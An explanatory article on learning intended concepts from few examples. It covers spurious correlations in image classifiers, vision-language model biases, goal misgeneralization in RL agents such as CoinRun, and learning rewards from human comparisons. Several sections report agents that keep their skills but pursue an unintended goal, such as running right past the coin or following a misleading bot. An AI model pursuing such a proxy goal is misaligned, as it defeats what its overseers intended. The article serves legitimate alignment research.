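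The number of dimensions matters in a way that is easy to miss. Take one labelled coati and one labelled numbat, two animals that the network has not learned to name. Suppose every picture lies at distance R from the centre of its cloud, the centres are L apart, and each cloud spreads evenly over D dimensions. For simplicity, let the two clouds spread at right angles to each other and to the line between their centres. The squared distance from a new coati to the labelled numbat is then 2R² + L². The squared distance to the labelled coati is 2R² on average, with a standard deviation of 2R²/√D. The rule fails when chance makes the second distance larger than the first, so the safety margin, in standard deviations, is

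L²√D / (2R²).

If the centres are only half as far apart as a picture is from its own centre, the rule is right about 73% of the time for D = 25 (a margin of 0.625) and about 89% for D = 100 (a margin of 1.25). More dimensions help because two random deviations are more likely to be nearly at right angles, which makes the distance between two coatis more predictable. Averaging five examples of each animal raises the accuracy to about 90% for D = 25 and over 99% for D = 100.

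Sorscher and colleagues found that a few examples gave high accuracy in deep networks and in recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The same approach could learn a visual concept from a description in words, without any labelled picture. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports that a pretrained network separated pairs of new objects very accurately, while a network with random weights and a classifier working directly on pixels did poorly. A few labels are enough because training on many other objects has already arranged the pictures into compact clusters.

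Brains and artificial networks may distinguish concepts differently. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, used brain scans to compare regions that distinguish concepts well with regions that don't. The main difference was the distance between the centres of the clouds. Across most layers of artificial networks, the main difference was the number of dimensions.

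The theory covers a choice between two concepts with separate clouds, such as coatis and numbats. It doesn't explain how a learner could tell whether a label on a coati means "coati", "mammal" or "animal", because the clouds for those concepts are nested. To choose among them, a learner needs something like the size principle, or an example of what the word excludes.

### The alien words as a test for AI models

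Sucholutsky and colleagues also gave their alien task to two image networks and to o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that handles both pictures and text. The image networks did no better than chance on six of the eight words, succeeding only on those for the shape and filling of the body. This result may be weak evidence about what the networks had represented, because the researchers reduced each picture to two numbers before training a classifier on it, which could easily have removed details of the antennas.

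The o1 model averaged 76% when it studied the words one at a time and about 50% when it did not. The researchers describe 50% as chance, so o1 must have been scored on each word separately, whereas the 40% for people is the share of aliens for which they got all eight words right. A model that got each word right 76% of the time, with independent mistakes, would label only 11% of aliens perfectly. That figure could be quite different if the mistakes were concentrated in a few words or a few aliens. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether o1 or the people learned more from the same 32 labels. But both did better when they took the words one at a time, with no extra labels.

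## Bird photographs where the background predicts the label

A few labelled pictures can teach a pretrained network to tell coatis from numbats. But if every coati in those pictures stands in a forest and every numbat on dry earth, the labels fit the backgrounds as well as the animals. Researchers often study this problem with Waterbirds, a dataset where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds from another collection.

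The 4,795 training images show 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (Some later papers swap the two kinds of bird when they list these numbers.) A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the same rule gets half of them right but misclassifies every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, a model's lowest accuracy across the four groups.

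Sagawa and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on Waterbirds in the standard way. It classified every training image correctly, and 97.3% of new images when the groups appeared in the same proportions as in training, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The training data contained 240 labels that contradict the background rule, so "background" was not strictly a rival concept. The network could still fit every label by mostly following the background and memorising the exceptions, much like the rule "powers of two except 4 and 32".

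To prevent this, Sagawa and colleagues trained the network using labels for the background of every image as well as the type of bird. Their method, *group DRO*, concentrates training on the groups with the highest error. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9%, and to 86.0% when they also stopped training early, before the network memorised the exceptions. The method requires a second judgement about each of the 4,795 training images.

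### Two heads that must differ

Lee and colleagues made the problem harder by removing the 240 exceptions. Every training waterbird is now on water and every landbird on land, so "bird type" and "background" fit the labels equally well. A standard network scored 7.0% on its worst group, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Their method, Diversify and Disambiguate, works as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled images in which the background does not predict the bird. The researchers used the original validation images, half of which are mismatched.
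2. Train one network with two *heads*, final layers that each turn the network's shared features into an answer. Both heads must fit the training labels.
3. During training, penalise the heads if their answers on the unlabelled images are related.
4. Find the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, ask people to label 16 of them, and keep the head that gets more of them right.

The penalty in the third step is the *mutual information* between the heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

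I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images on which the first head answers a and the second answers b. Suppose each head answers "waterbird" half of the time. If they always agree, I is 1 bit. If they always disagree, I is also 1 bit, because each answer still reveals the other. If one head follows the bird and the other follows the background, all four combinations are equally common and I is 0. A penalty that simply rewarded disagreement could produce two heads that use the same feature in opposite ways.

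With this method, worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a plain ensemble of two models. Using labels to choose between the ensemble's members raised its score only to 36.0%, so the labels helped little without the penalty that made the heads differ.

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of labels. Their method did better with four labels than two alternatives did with 128. One alternative added the newly labelled images to the training data, and the other retrained only the network's last layer on them. However, neither used the unlabelled images, which account for part of the method's advantage.

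In another test, each picture joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. All the training pictures paired 0 with a car and 1 with a truck, and the intended concept was the vehicle. Standard training did no better than guessing on new combinations, while Diversify and Disambiguate exceeded 75%. One targeted label was enough to find the better head, whereas labelling randomly chosen pictures took up to 32 labels. A person could also choose the better head without labelling any new pictures, by looking at heat maps of the regions each head relied on, because one map highlighted the digit and the other highlighted the vehicle.

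### Why choosing a head takes so few labels

Suppose there are N heads, and the best is more accurate than each of the others by at least d. People label m images drawn at random. To compare the best head with one of the others, score each image +1 if only the best head is right, −1 if only the other is right, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is at least d. The other head can win or tie only if the m scores add up to zero or less, which means that their average falls short of its expected value by at least d. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−md²/2) for independent scores between −1 and 1. Adding up the probabilities for the N − 1 other heads gives

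P(wrong head) ≤ (N − 1)e^(−md²/2).

For two heads, a gap of 0.8 and 16 labels, the exponent is −16 × 0.64 / 2 = −5.12, and the bound is 0.6%. The paper's bound is 2Ne^(−md²/2), or 2.4% here. It is looser because it requires every head's measured accuracy to be close to its true accuracy, when only the differences between heads matter. Even the tighter bound is conservative. If the heads always disagree and the better one is right 90% of the time, it fails to score higher on 16 labels only about once in 16,000 attempts.

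The number of heads matters much less than the gap between them. For a 95% chance of choosing correctly with a gap of 0.8, the tighter bound requires 10 labels for two heads and 24 for a hundred. With two heads and a gap of 0.1, it requires 600.

Targeting images on which the heads disagree helps by widening the gap between their accuracies. Suppose one head's predictions always match the bird and the other's always match the background. Their accuracies are 100% and 50% on random test images, but 100% and 0% on images where they disagree. Doubling the gap cuts the number of labels the bound requires from 24 to 6, though in this ideal case labeling one image where they disagree is enough. Neither bound strictly covers the experiments with targeted labels, because Lee and colleagues chose the images with the most disagreement rather than a random sample of all the images with disagreement.

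If labellers make errors at the same rate e whichever head is right, the measured gap shrinks from d to d(1 − 2e). With 10% errors, a gap of 0.8 becomes 0.64, and the bound for two heads rises from 10 labels to 15. If the background misleads the labellers too, so that they mislabel most of the disputed images, more labels make choosing the wrong head more likely. The same would happen if the labels came from a weaker model with the same bias. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a related weakness in methods that correct for spurious features during training. Even a method designed for noisy labels does substantially worse when errors are concentrated in one subgroup.

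### What the count of sixteen leaves out

Sixteen labels are enough partly because many of the unlabelled images are mismatched. These are the validation images, and half of them are mismatched because Sagawa and colleagues knew which feature was spurious when they made them. If the images came in the same proportions as the original training data, only one in twenty would be mismatched.

The method also works only if one of the heads has learned the intended concept. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature because few of the blond people are men. Diversify and Disambiguate reached a worst-group accuracy of only 55.0%, probably because neither head had learned hair colour cleanly, in which case more labels would not have helped. Forcing the heads to differ can even lower accuracy. In a version of CelebA where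 wavy hair always went with high cheekbones, standard training scored 71.9% on wavy hair and Diversify and Disambiguate scored 67.1%.

Two heads may be too few. Teney and colleagues tested collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. A model trained in the standard way used only a few pixels of the easiest picture, a handwritten digit. When the researchers trained at least four models to rely on different features, they found one model for each picture. Their experiments on real images suggest that there can be many more than two predictive features. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the benefit of training more models levelled off at about 10 to 14.

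Choosing among that many models may take many labels if their accuracies are close. For twelve models and a gap of ten percentage points, the bound above requires 1,079 labels. Teney and colleagues found that the best model for one new hospital was usually not the best for another, so they needed labels from each hospital to choose well. Labels for 1% of a hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, were enough to rank the models almost exactly as the full test did.

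Medical images also show that the benefit can be modest when nobody has constructed the spurious feature. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a chest drain, which doctors insert as treatment, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain. Lee and colleagues measured how often a classifier ranks an untreated patient with a collapsed lung above a person without one. Their method raised this from 71.7% to 73.7%.

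*Tuning*, the choice of training settings, can also require background labels. Just Train Twice, an older method, trains a network, gives more weight to the images it got wrong, and trains again. It doesn't use background labels in training, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7%. But the researchers had chosen its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires knowing their backgrounds. When the settings were chosen by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%. For Diversify and Disambiguate, the same change lowered it only from 85.6% to 81.0% on the same data.

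### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, 2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no birds on mismatched backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. The first network had learned the birds' features almost as well, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

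The *Deep Feature Reweighting* method fits a new last layer to a small set of images in which all four groups are equally common, and keeps the rest of the network unchanged. On the original Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO's 91.4%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

To assemble the balanced set, people have to judge both the bird and the background. The new layer must also learn how to weigh about two thousand features, which may explain why retraining with 128 labels did worse in Lee and colleagues' comparison than using four labels to choose between two heads. But retraining can combine features in ways neither head did, so it can succeed when both heads perform poorly, as on CelebA.

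Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never learned or has discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the intended feature was hard to recover when a much simpler one predicted every label, as in the pictures that joined digits to vehicles. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by fitting the new classifier to features from all layers.

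### Letting the model choose its examples

Both methods need a suitable collection of images in advance. Tamkin and colleagues instead used a pretrained model to select the training images on which its predictions were least certain. The fivefold reduction in labels mentioned earlier was on Waterbirds. The gain there came mainly from mismatched images, on which accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than when the images to label were chosen at random. The reduction was smaller on other data, at 1.8 times for wildlife-camera photographs, 1.6 times for recognising people in scenes with trees or buildings, and 1.3 times for product reviews.

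A model that has learned about both birds and backgrounds is likely to be uncertain when the two suggest different labels. Tamkin and colleagues found that simple classifiers separated the four combinations of bird and background far better with features from a pretrained network than with features from an untrained one. The amount of pretraining also mattered. On the wildlife photographs, a model pretrained on a smaller version of ImageNet did no better when it chose which photographs to have labeled than when they were chosen at random.

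Finding the right images doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from them. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labelled images and added 500 in batches of 100. On pictures that joined digits to other objects, 3.6% of randomly selected images were mismatched, compared with 30% to 54% of those chosen by three targeted methods. But the 500 new images are only a tenth of the final training set, and a large network can memorise them. On Waterbirds, adding images chosen by BADGE, one of the targeted methods, gave 39.1% accuracy on mismatched birds, compared with 43.8% from adding random images.

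Chew and Wang therefore used the new labels to test how well the model generalised from the old ones. Let θ be the network's weights, L₀ its error on the old images and L₁ its error on a new batch. Standard training minimises the error on all the images together. In its simplest form, their method minimises

L₀(θ) + L₁(θ − η∇L₀(θ)),

where θ − η∇L₀(θ) stands for the weights after one small training step on the old images. The second term is low only if learning from the old images also helps with the new ones. A step towards "water means waterbird" fails this test when the new batch is full of waterbirds on land. With later batches treated in a similar way, accuracy on mismatched birds rose to 69.0% using BADGE. The number of labels was the same as before, so the improvement came from using the answers to change the learner's prior.

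### Correction without background labels

Recent methods try to avoid asking people about the spurious feature at all. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for images that lie closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of their own. If the background strongly influences the network, these are mostly images of birds on mismatched backgrounds. The method uses them to estimate what each class would look like without the spurious feature, then adjusts the features and the classifier accordingly.

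The table compares worst-group accuracy on the original data sets, which include mismatched images. The results come from several papers, so small differences may not mean much.

| Method | Images with a label for background or gender | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | none | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Just Train Twice | validation, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
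| Diversify and Disambiguate | none | 81.0% | 55.0% |
| Li and colleagues | none | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Li and colleagues come close to the methods that use such labels. They still use bird labels for the validation images, half of which contradict the background rule, so they do not avoid informative labels altogether. Their method also needs the spurious feature to be strong. In their simplified model, it finds the exceptions if (2ρ − 1)B² > 1, where ρ is the share of examples that follow the spurious pattern and B is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the intended one. B must exceed 1.05 when 95% of examples follow the pattern, and 2.2 when 60% do.

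Most correction methods still depend on people who know what the spurious feature is. All but one of the methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) need labels for it. People may need to label only a few images, however. In *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, experts pick a few examples of each value of the spurious feature. The method turns these into prototypes, as in the digit puzzles, and uses them to label the remaining images.

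High scores on Waterbirds may also not carry over to other mixtures of species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species appeared in the smallest group, and the worst-group accuracy of most methods dropped notably. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a model may learn about those species rather than about waterbirds in general.

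### Models that learn from captions

Vision-language models, which are trained on pictures and text, can classify images without any labels for the task. A user describes the classes in words, and the model picks the description that best matches the picture. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 such models. In one test, UrbanCars, the model classifies a car as a city type, such as a compact, or a country type, such as a pickup. Both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can lead the model to the wrong answer.

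Across the models, model size had a correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. For the amount of training data, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.41, respectively. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7%, while those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1%. These models differed in other ways too, but comparisons between more closely matched models also tended to favour larger and better-filtered collections. Even when a description in words names the intended concept, the model's prior determines which pictures it associates with those words.

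Models that answer questions about pictures have similar problems. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o and human reviewers to narrow these down to 124 where a spurious feature had probably caused the mistake. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to answer "rainy" despite visible sunshine. For each of the 124 questions, they then made ten artificial images with the same misleading feature.

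All fifteen models tested scored below chance (40.7%) on the original 124 questions, with the best reaching 37.9%. GPT-4o was bound to do badly because the questions were chosen from its own mistakes, and other models may make similar ones. The artificial images are a fairer test, and the best model scored 51.5% on them. On ordinary questions, the fifteen models scored between 64% and 85%. The models included o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

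Yang and colleagues then trained two smaller models on roughly 870 artificial images covering about 70% of the spurious features, and tested them on features they had not seen. Accuracy on the misleading questions rose from 41.6% to 80.0% for a Llama model and from 35.2% to 78.4% for a Qwen model. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama and from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to pay more attention to the whole scene, and that they normally rely on shortcuts to do well. The models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which would also fit training data where that answer is always wrong. When the researchers added ordinary questions to the training data, the Llama model scored 71.2% on the misleading questions and 64.7% on the ordinary ones, still below its original 73.4%.

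This training was possible because people had already found 124 spurious features. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes finding the spurious associations in a vision-language model as an ongoing challenge, because nobody knows all of them in advance. Earlier search methods look for groups of images on which a model does badly at a particular task. *SPELUNKA* aims to find and name the associations without specifying a task, so people can look for them before they know how they will use the model.

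## A game agent that runs right instead of fetching the coin

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a numerical score called the reward. Training gradually adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward serves the same purpose as the labels for the bird photographs, and it can leave the intended goal just as ambiguous.

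CoinRun is a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left, must avoid monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. An agent that learns "go right" therefore earns the same reward in every training level as one that learns "get the coin", however many levels there are.

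### What happened when the coin moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The behaviour was the same across ten random seeds. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that in a new situation an agent keeps the skills it learned but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. The reward in training was correct, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin.

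An agent that loses its skills may do less harm than one that keeps them and pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was supposed to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

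CoinRun has more than two rival goals, because the agent might also have been heading for the wall where running right always ended in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept running right. The agent's network has a second output that estimates the reward still to come. This estimate was highest just before the wall, and having a coin in view made no discernible difference to it. The agent's actions therefore fitted the goal "go right", but its reward estimates fitted "reach the wall".

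### Which goal the agent prefers

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned "go right" because it is easier to learn than "get the coin". In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour more often than shape.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Some agents had one such goal, and others had two in succession. They then offered each agent every possible pair of 24 objects. The choices were fairly coherent. When they fitted one score per object, the scores predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90%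 of the pairs left out of the fit. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even when the second goal did not share the preferred feature. An agent's prior therefore depends partly on its training history, and the number of examples needed to correct a goal in one experiment may not apply to another.

### Levels that separate the goals

One remedy is to move the coin in some of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0% to 20% of levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. A commenter on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the experiment, read the graph as showing that 2% cut the failures to a third. He also noticed that agents trained with more randomly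 placed coins died or got stuck more often.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. The possible positions were 10% of the level apart, presumably at 80%, 90% and 100% of its length, so about two thirds of the levels had a coin away from the end. Almost 100 million levels were available for training, so about 67 million had a displaced coin, though the agents may not have played them all. The experiment tested how widely the coins had to be spread, so it doesn't show how few levels would have been enough.

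Coins in the last fifth also fit the rule "run to the last fifth, then look for the coin". The agents learned the more general goal anyway, so their prior must have favoured it. Langosco and colleagues found that varying the position helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese that originally always lay in the top right corner. When they placed the cheese at different points in a region around that corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

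These are counts of levels, not of human labels. The game gives the reward automatically, using a rule that somebody wrote once. If a person had to judge every level with a displaced coin, even the 2% share would require about 2,000 judgements.

### One choice between two pictures

A different approach, from work on *concept extrapolation*, needed only one human answer. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines the term as extending a concept safely from a narrow setting to a more general one. Its example is death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. That definition worked as long as a stopped heart always went with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. After medical advances made it possible to revive people whose hearts had stopped, the definition generally shifted to brain death.

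Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) to the game:

1. The agent trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and saved what it saw during the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward there.
3. ACE compared these pictures with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
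4. A person looked at one typical high-scoring picture for each candidate and picked the one that matched the intended goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with displaced coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The researchers then tested four agents on 50,000 new levels with the coin in a random place. The "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two candidate rewards, without a human choosing between them.

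| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy of moving and jumping right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.4% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.7% |

The simple policy shows how often an agent hits the coin by accident. The final agent beat the standard one by 12.6 percentage points, but the prudent agent achieved half of that gain without asking anyone. Some of the gain may come from extra practice on levels with displaced coins, which the standard agent didn't get. Still, the final agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had jumped over, in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The final agent failed to get the coin in 28% of levels, and the paper doesn't report how often it died on the way.

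ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how it arrived at exactly these two candidates. Armstrong and Gorman, two of the five authors, work for Aligned AI, the company behind it. The team tested ACE on only one game and reports one score for each agent, with no repeated training runs. Their percentages cannot be compared with those of Langosco and colleagues, who scored their agents differently.

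### Why one answer can replace thousands of levels

Like Diversify and Disambiguate, the method for bird photographs, ACE identifies the rival concepts before it asks for a label. The person then recognises a picture, which provides the one bit of information needed to choose between them.

Ordinary training changes the network's weights slightly after each round of play, in whatever direction seems to raise the reward, without a list of rival goals to choose from. Suppose 2% of levels have a random coin, and an agent that always runs right gets 59% of those coins by accident. Pursuing the coin instead would raise its success rate across all levels by at most 0.02 × 41 = 0.8 percentage points. Training has to detect this small advantage among all the other reasons an agent wins or loses. It also has to build a network that recognises coins and steers towards them, which takes much more than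 one bit of information.

The single bit was enough only because ACE had already used the 50 unrewarded levels to help find the intended goal. If it had proposed "go right" and "reach the wall", both pictures would have been wrong, and the person's answer could not have helped.

### Training where the agent does worst

If levels that separate the goals are rare, a training program can look for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) does this by measuring an agent's *regret*, which is the best possible agent's expected reward in a level minus this agent's expected reward. An agent that ignores the cheese and runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, and high regret when it is elsewhere. *Minimax-regret training* tries to make the agent's highest regret on any level as low as possible. In practice,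 one part of the program keeps selecting levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them.

They prove that this helps. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the intended goal from the wrong one. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses no reward in the other levels and at most 1 in each separating level, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If training can stop at any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no greater than ε, it can stop at this one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar lemma about any training environment that fits two substantially different goals.

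If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. If training gets within ε of this minimum, the agent's regret is at most ε in every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels, even one in which every level separates the goals.

The researchers tested the idea in three kinds of maze, varying the share of training levels that separated the goals from 10% down to 0.001%. In two kinds, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal unless the share was about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough. The best minimax-regret method worked in all three at every share, down to one level in 100,000. However, it used the exact best possible score for each level, which a program can calculate for small mazes but rarely for realistic tasks.

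When the same method had to estimate the best score from past play, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex maze, where the agent collects keys and opens chests. The agent seldom does well by chance in the separating levels there, so the program may underestimate the best possible score and overlook those levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is about improving these estimates. The original training data doesn't need to include separating levels if the program can create them by editing other levels.

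Minimax-regret training also assumes that the reward is correct in the levels that separate the two goals. The program can find a level with the cheese outside the corner, but it calculates regret using a reward already defined as reaching the cheese. The method therefore automates the search for informative examples, but people must still decide what counts as success in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in such unusual cases.

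### Agents that ask for help

Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent could track all the goals that fit its training and defer to people when those goals disagree. They warn that an agent that acts alone only when all the goals agree may be too cautious.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler rule in CoinRun, where the agent asked for help whenever it was unsure what to do. The agent had trained with the coin at the right-hand end. When it asked for help, a mentor agent trained with randomly placed coins chose the next action. Even rare requests improved the results, but the agent asked mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall and rarely when it came across the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better for the same number of requests, probably because more of the help came early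 in the level.

To find out why, the researchers trained separate programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. A program given the game's picture asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A program given only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent does not represent the coin at all. jbkjr and Langosco had found less clear evidence in their own agent, whose network seemed to respond to coins differently depending on the surroundings. If an agent has no representation of the coin, it cannot detect from its internal state that the coin is in an unusual place, so it cannot direct its questions to those cases.

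In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) later proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can learn to act well despite the risk of irreversible mistakes, while the share of steps on which it asks a mentor for help falls towards zero. One condition is that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations, which would be difficult for an agent that cannot tell a level with a displaced coin from an ordinary one.

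*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor when the reward it expects falls too low, and at random moments that become rarer over time. In a network like the one Langosco and colleagues trained, expected reward would probably drop too late, because the coin hardly affected the network's estimates. The random handovers might still help, as random requests did in CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) offers a benchmark for comparing such methods when the agent has no contact with the expert during training.

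A robot can also ask about the goal itself, instead of what to do next. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that people teaching a robot can attend to only some aspects of a task at once. Their robot directs its questions at the features that this teaching left unclear, and tells the person which features each question is about. People answer by stating a preference, and the robot infers the reward from their answers. In simulations with few questions, this targeting did up to 30.8% better than a standard method for choosing questions. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each improved the result, and they worked better together.

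## A simulated backflip taught by human comparisons

In CoinRun, the game supplied the reward. For many tasks, nobody can write a rule for the reward, but people can recognise success. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by repeatedly choosing the better of two video clips, each one to two seconds long. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

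A choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, so the robot learned the backflip from no more than about 900 bits of human judgement. It also practised a great deal without human feedback. Across the paper's experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

### From comparisons to a reward

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The robot practises, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of a predicted reward.
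2. A program picks pairs of clips from this practice and shows them to a person.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher totals to the clips that people prefer.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards added up over the two clips. The method assumes that

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, and chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the predictor to make people's answers as probable as possible. Since people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random.

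To choose the pairs, they trained three predictors on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. The results were mixed, and on some tasks random pairs worked better. Lee and colleagues later chose bird photographs in a similar way.

Continuing the comparisons throughout training mattered more. When people made them all at the start, the predictor captured only part of the intended reward. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Clips of an untrained agent probably contain few situations where those two goals conflict.

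Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. With 700 comparisons, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Seven Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of one of them, Qbert.

### Different rewards, same best behaviour

Many reward functions fit the same 900 answers. For example, adding 5 to the reward at every moment adds the same amount to two clips of equal length, so comparing them can't reveal the change. The addition also leaves the best behaviour the same, as long as the robot can't shorten or prolong the task. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best behaviour either.

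A less obvious change is *potential-based shaping*. It assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for every step. The discount factor γ is the weight given to a reward one step later.

Suppose a robot can be in room A or room B, earns 1 for every step that ends in B, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its best plan is to go to B and stay there. Now give A a potential of 10 and B a potential of 0.

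| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Move from A to B | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

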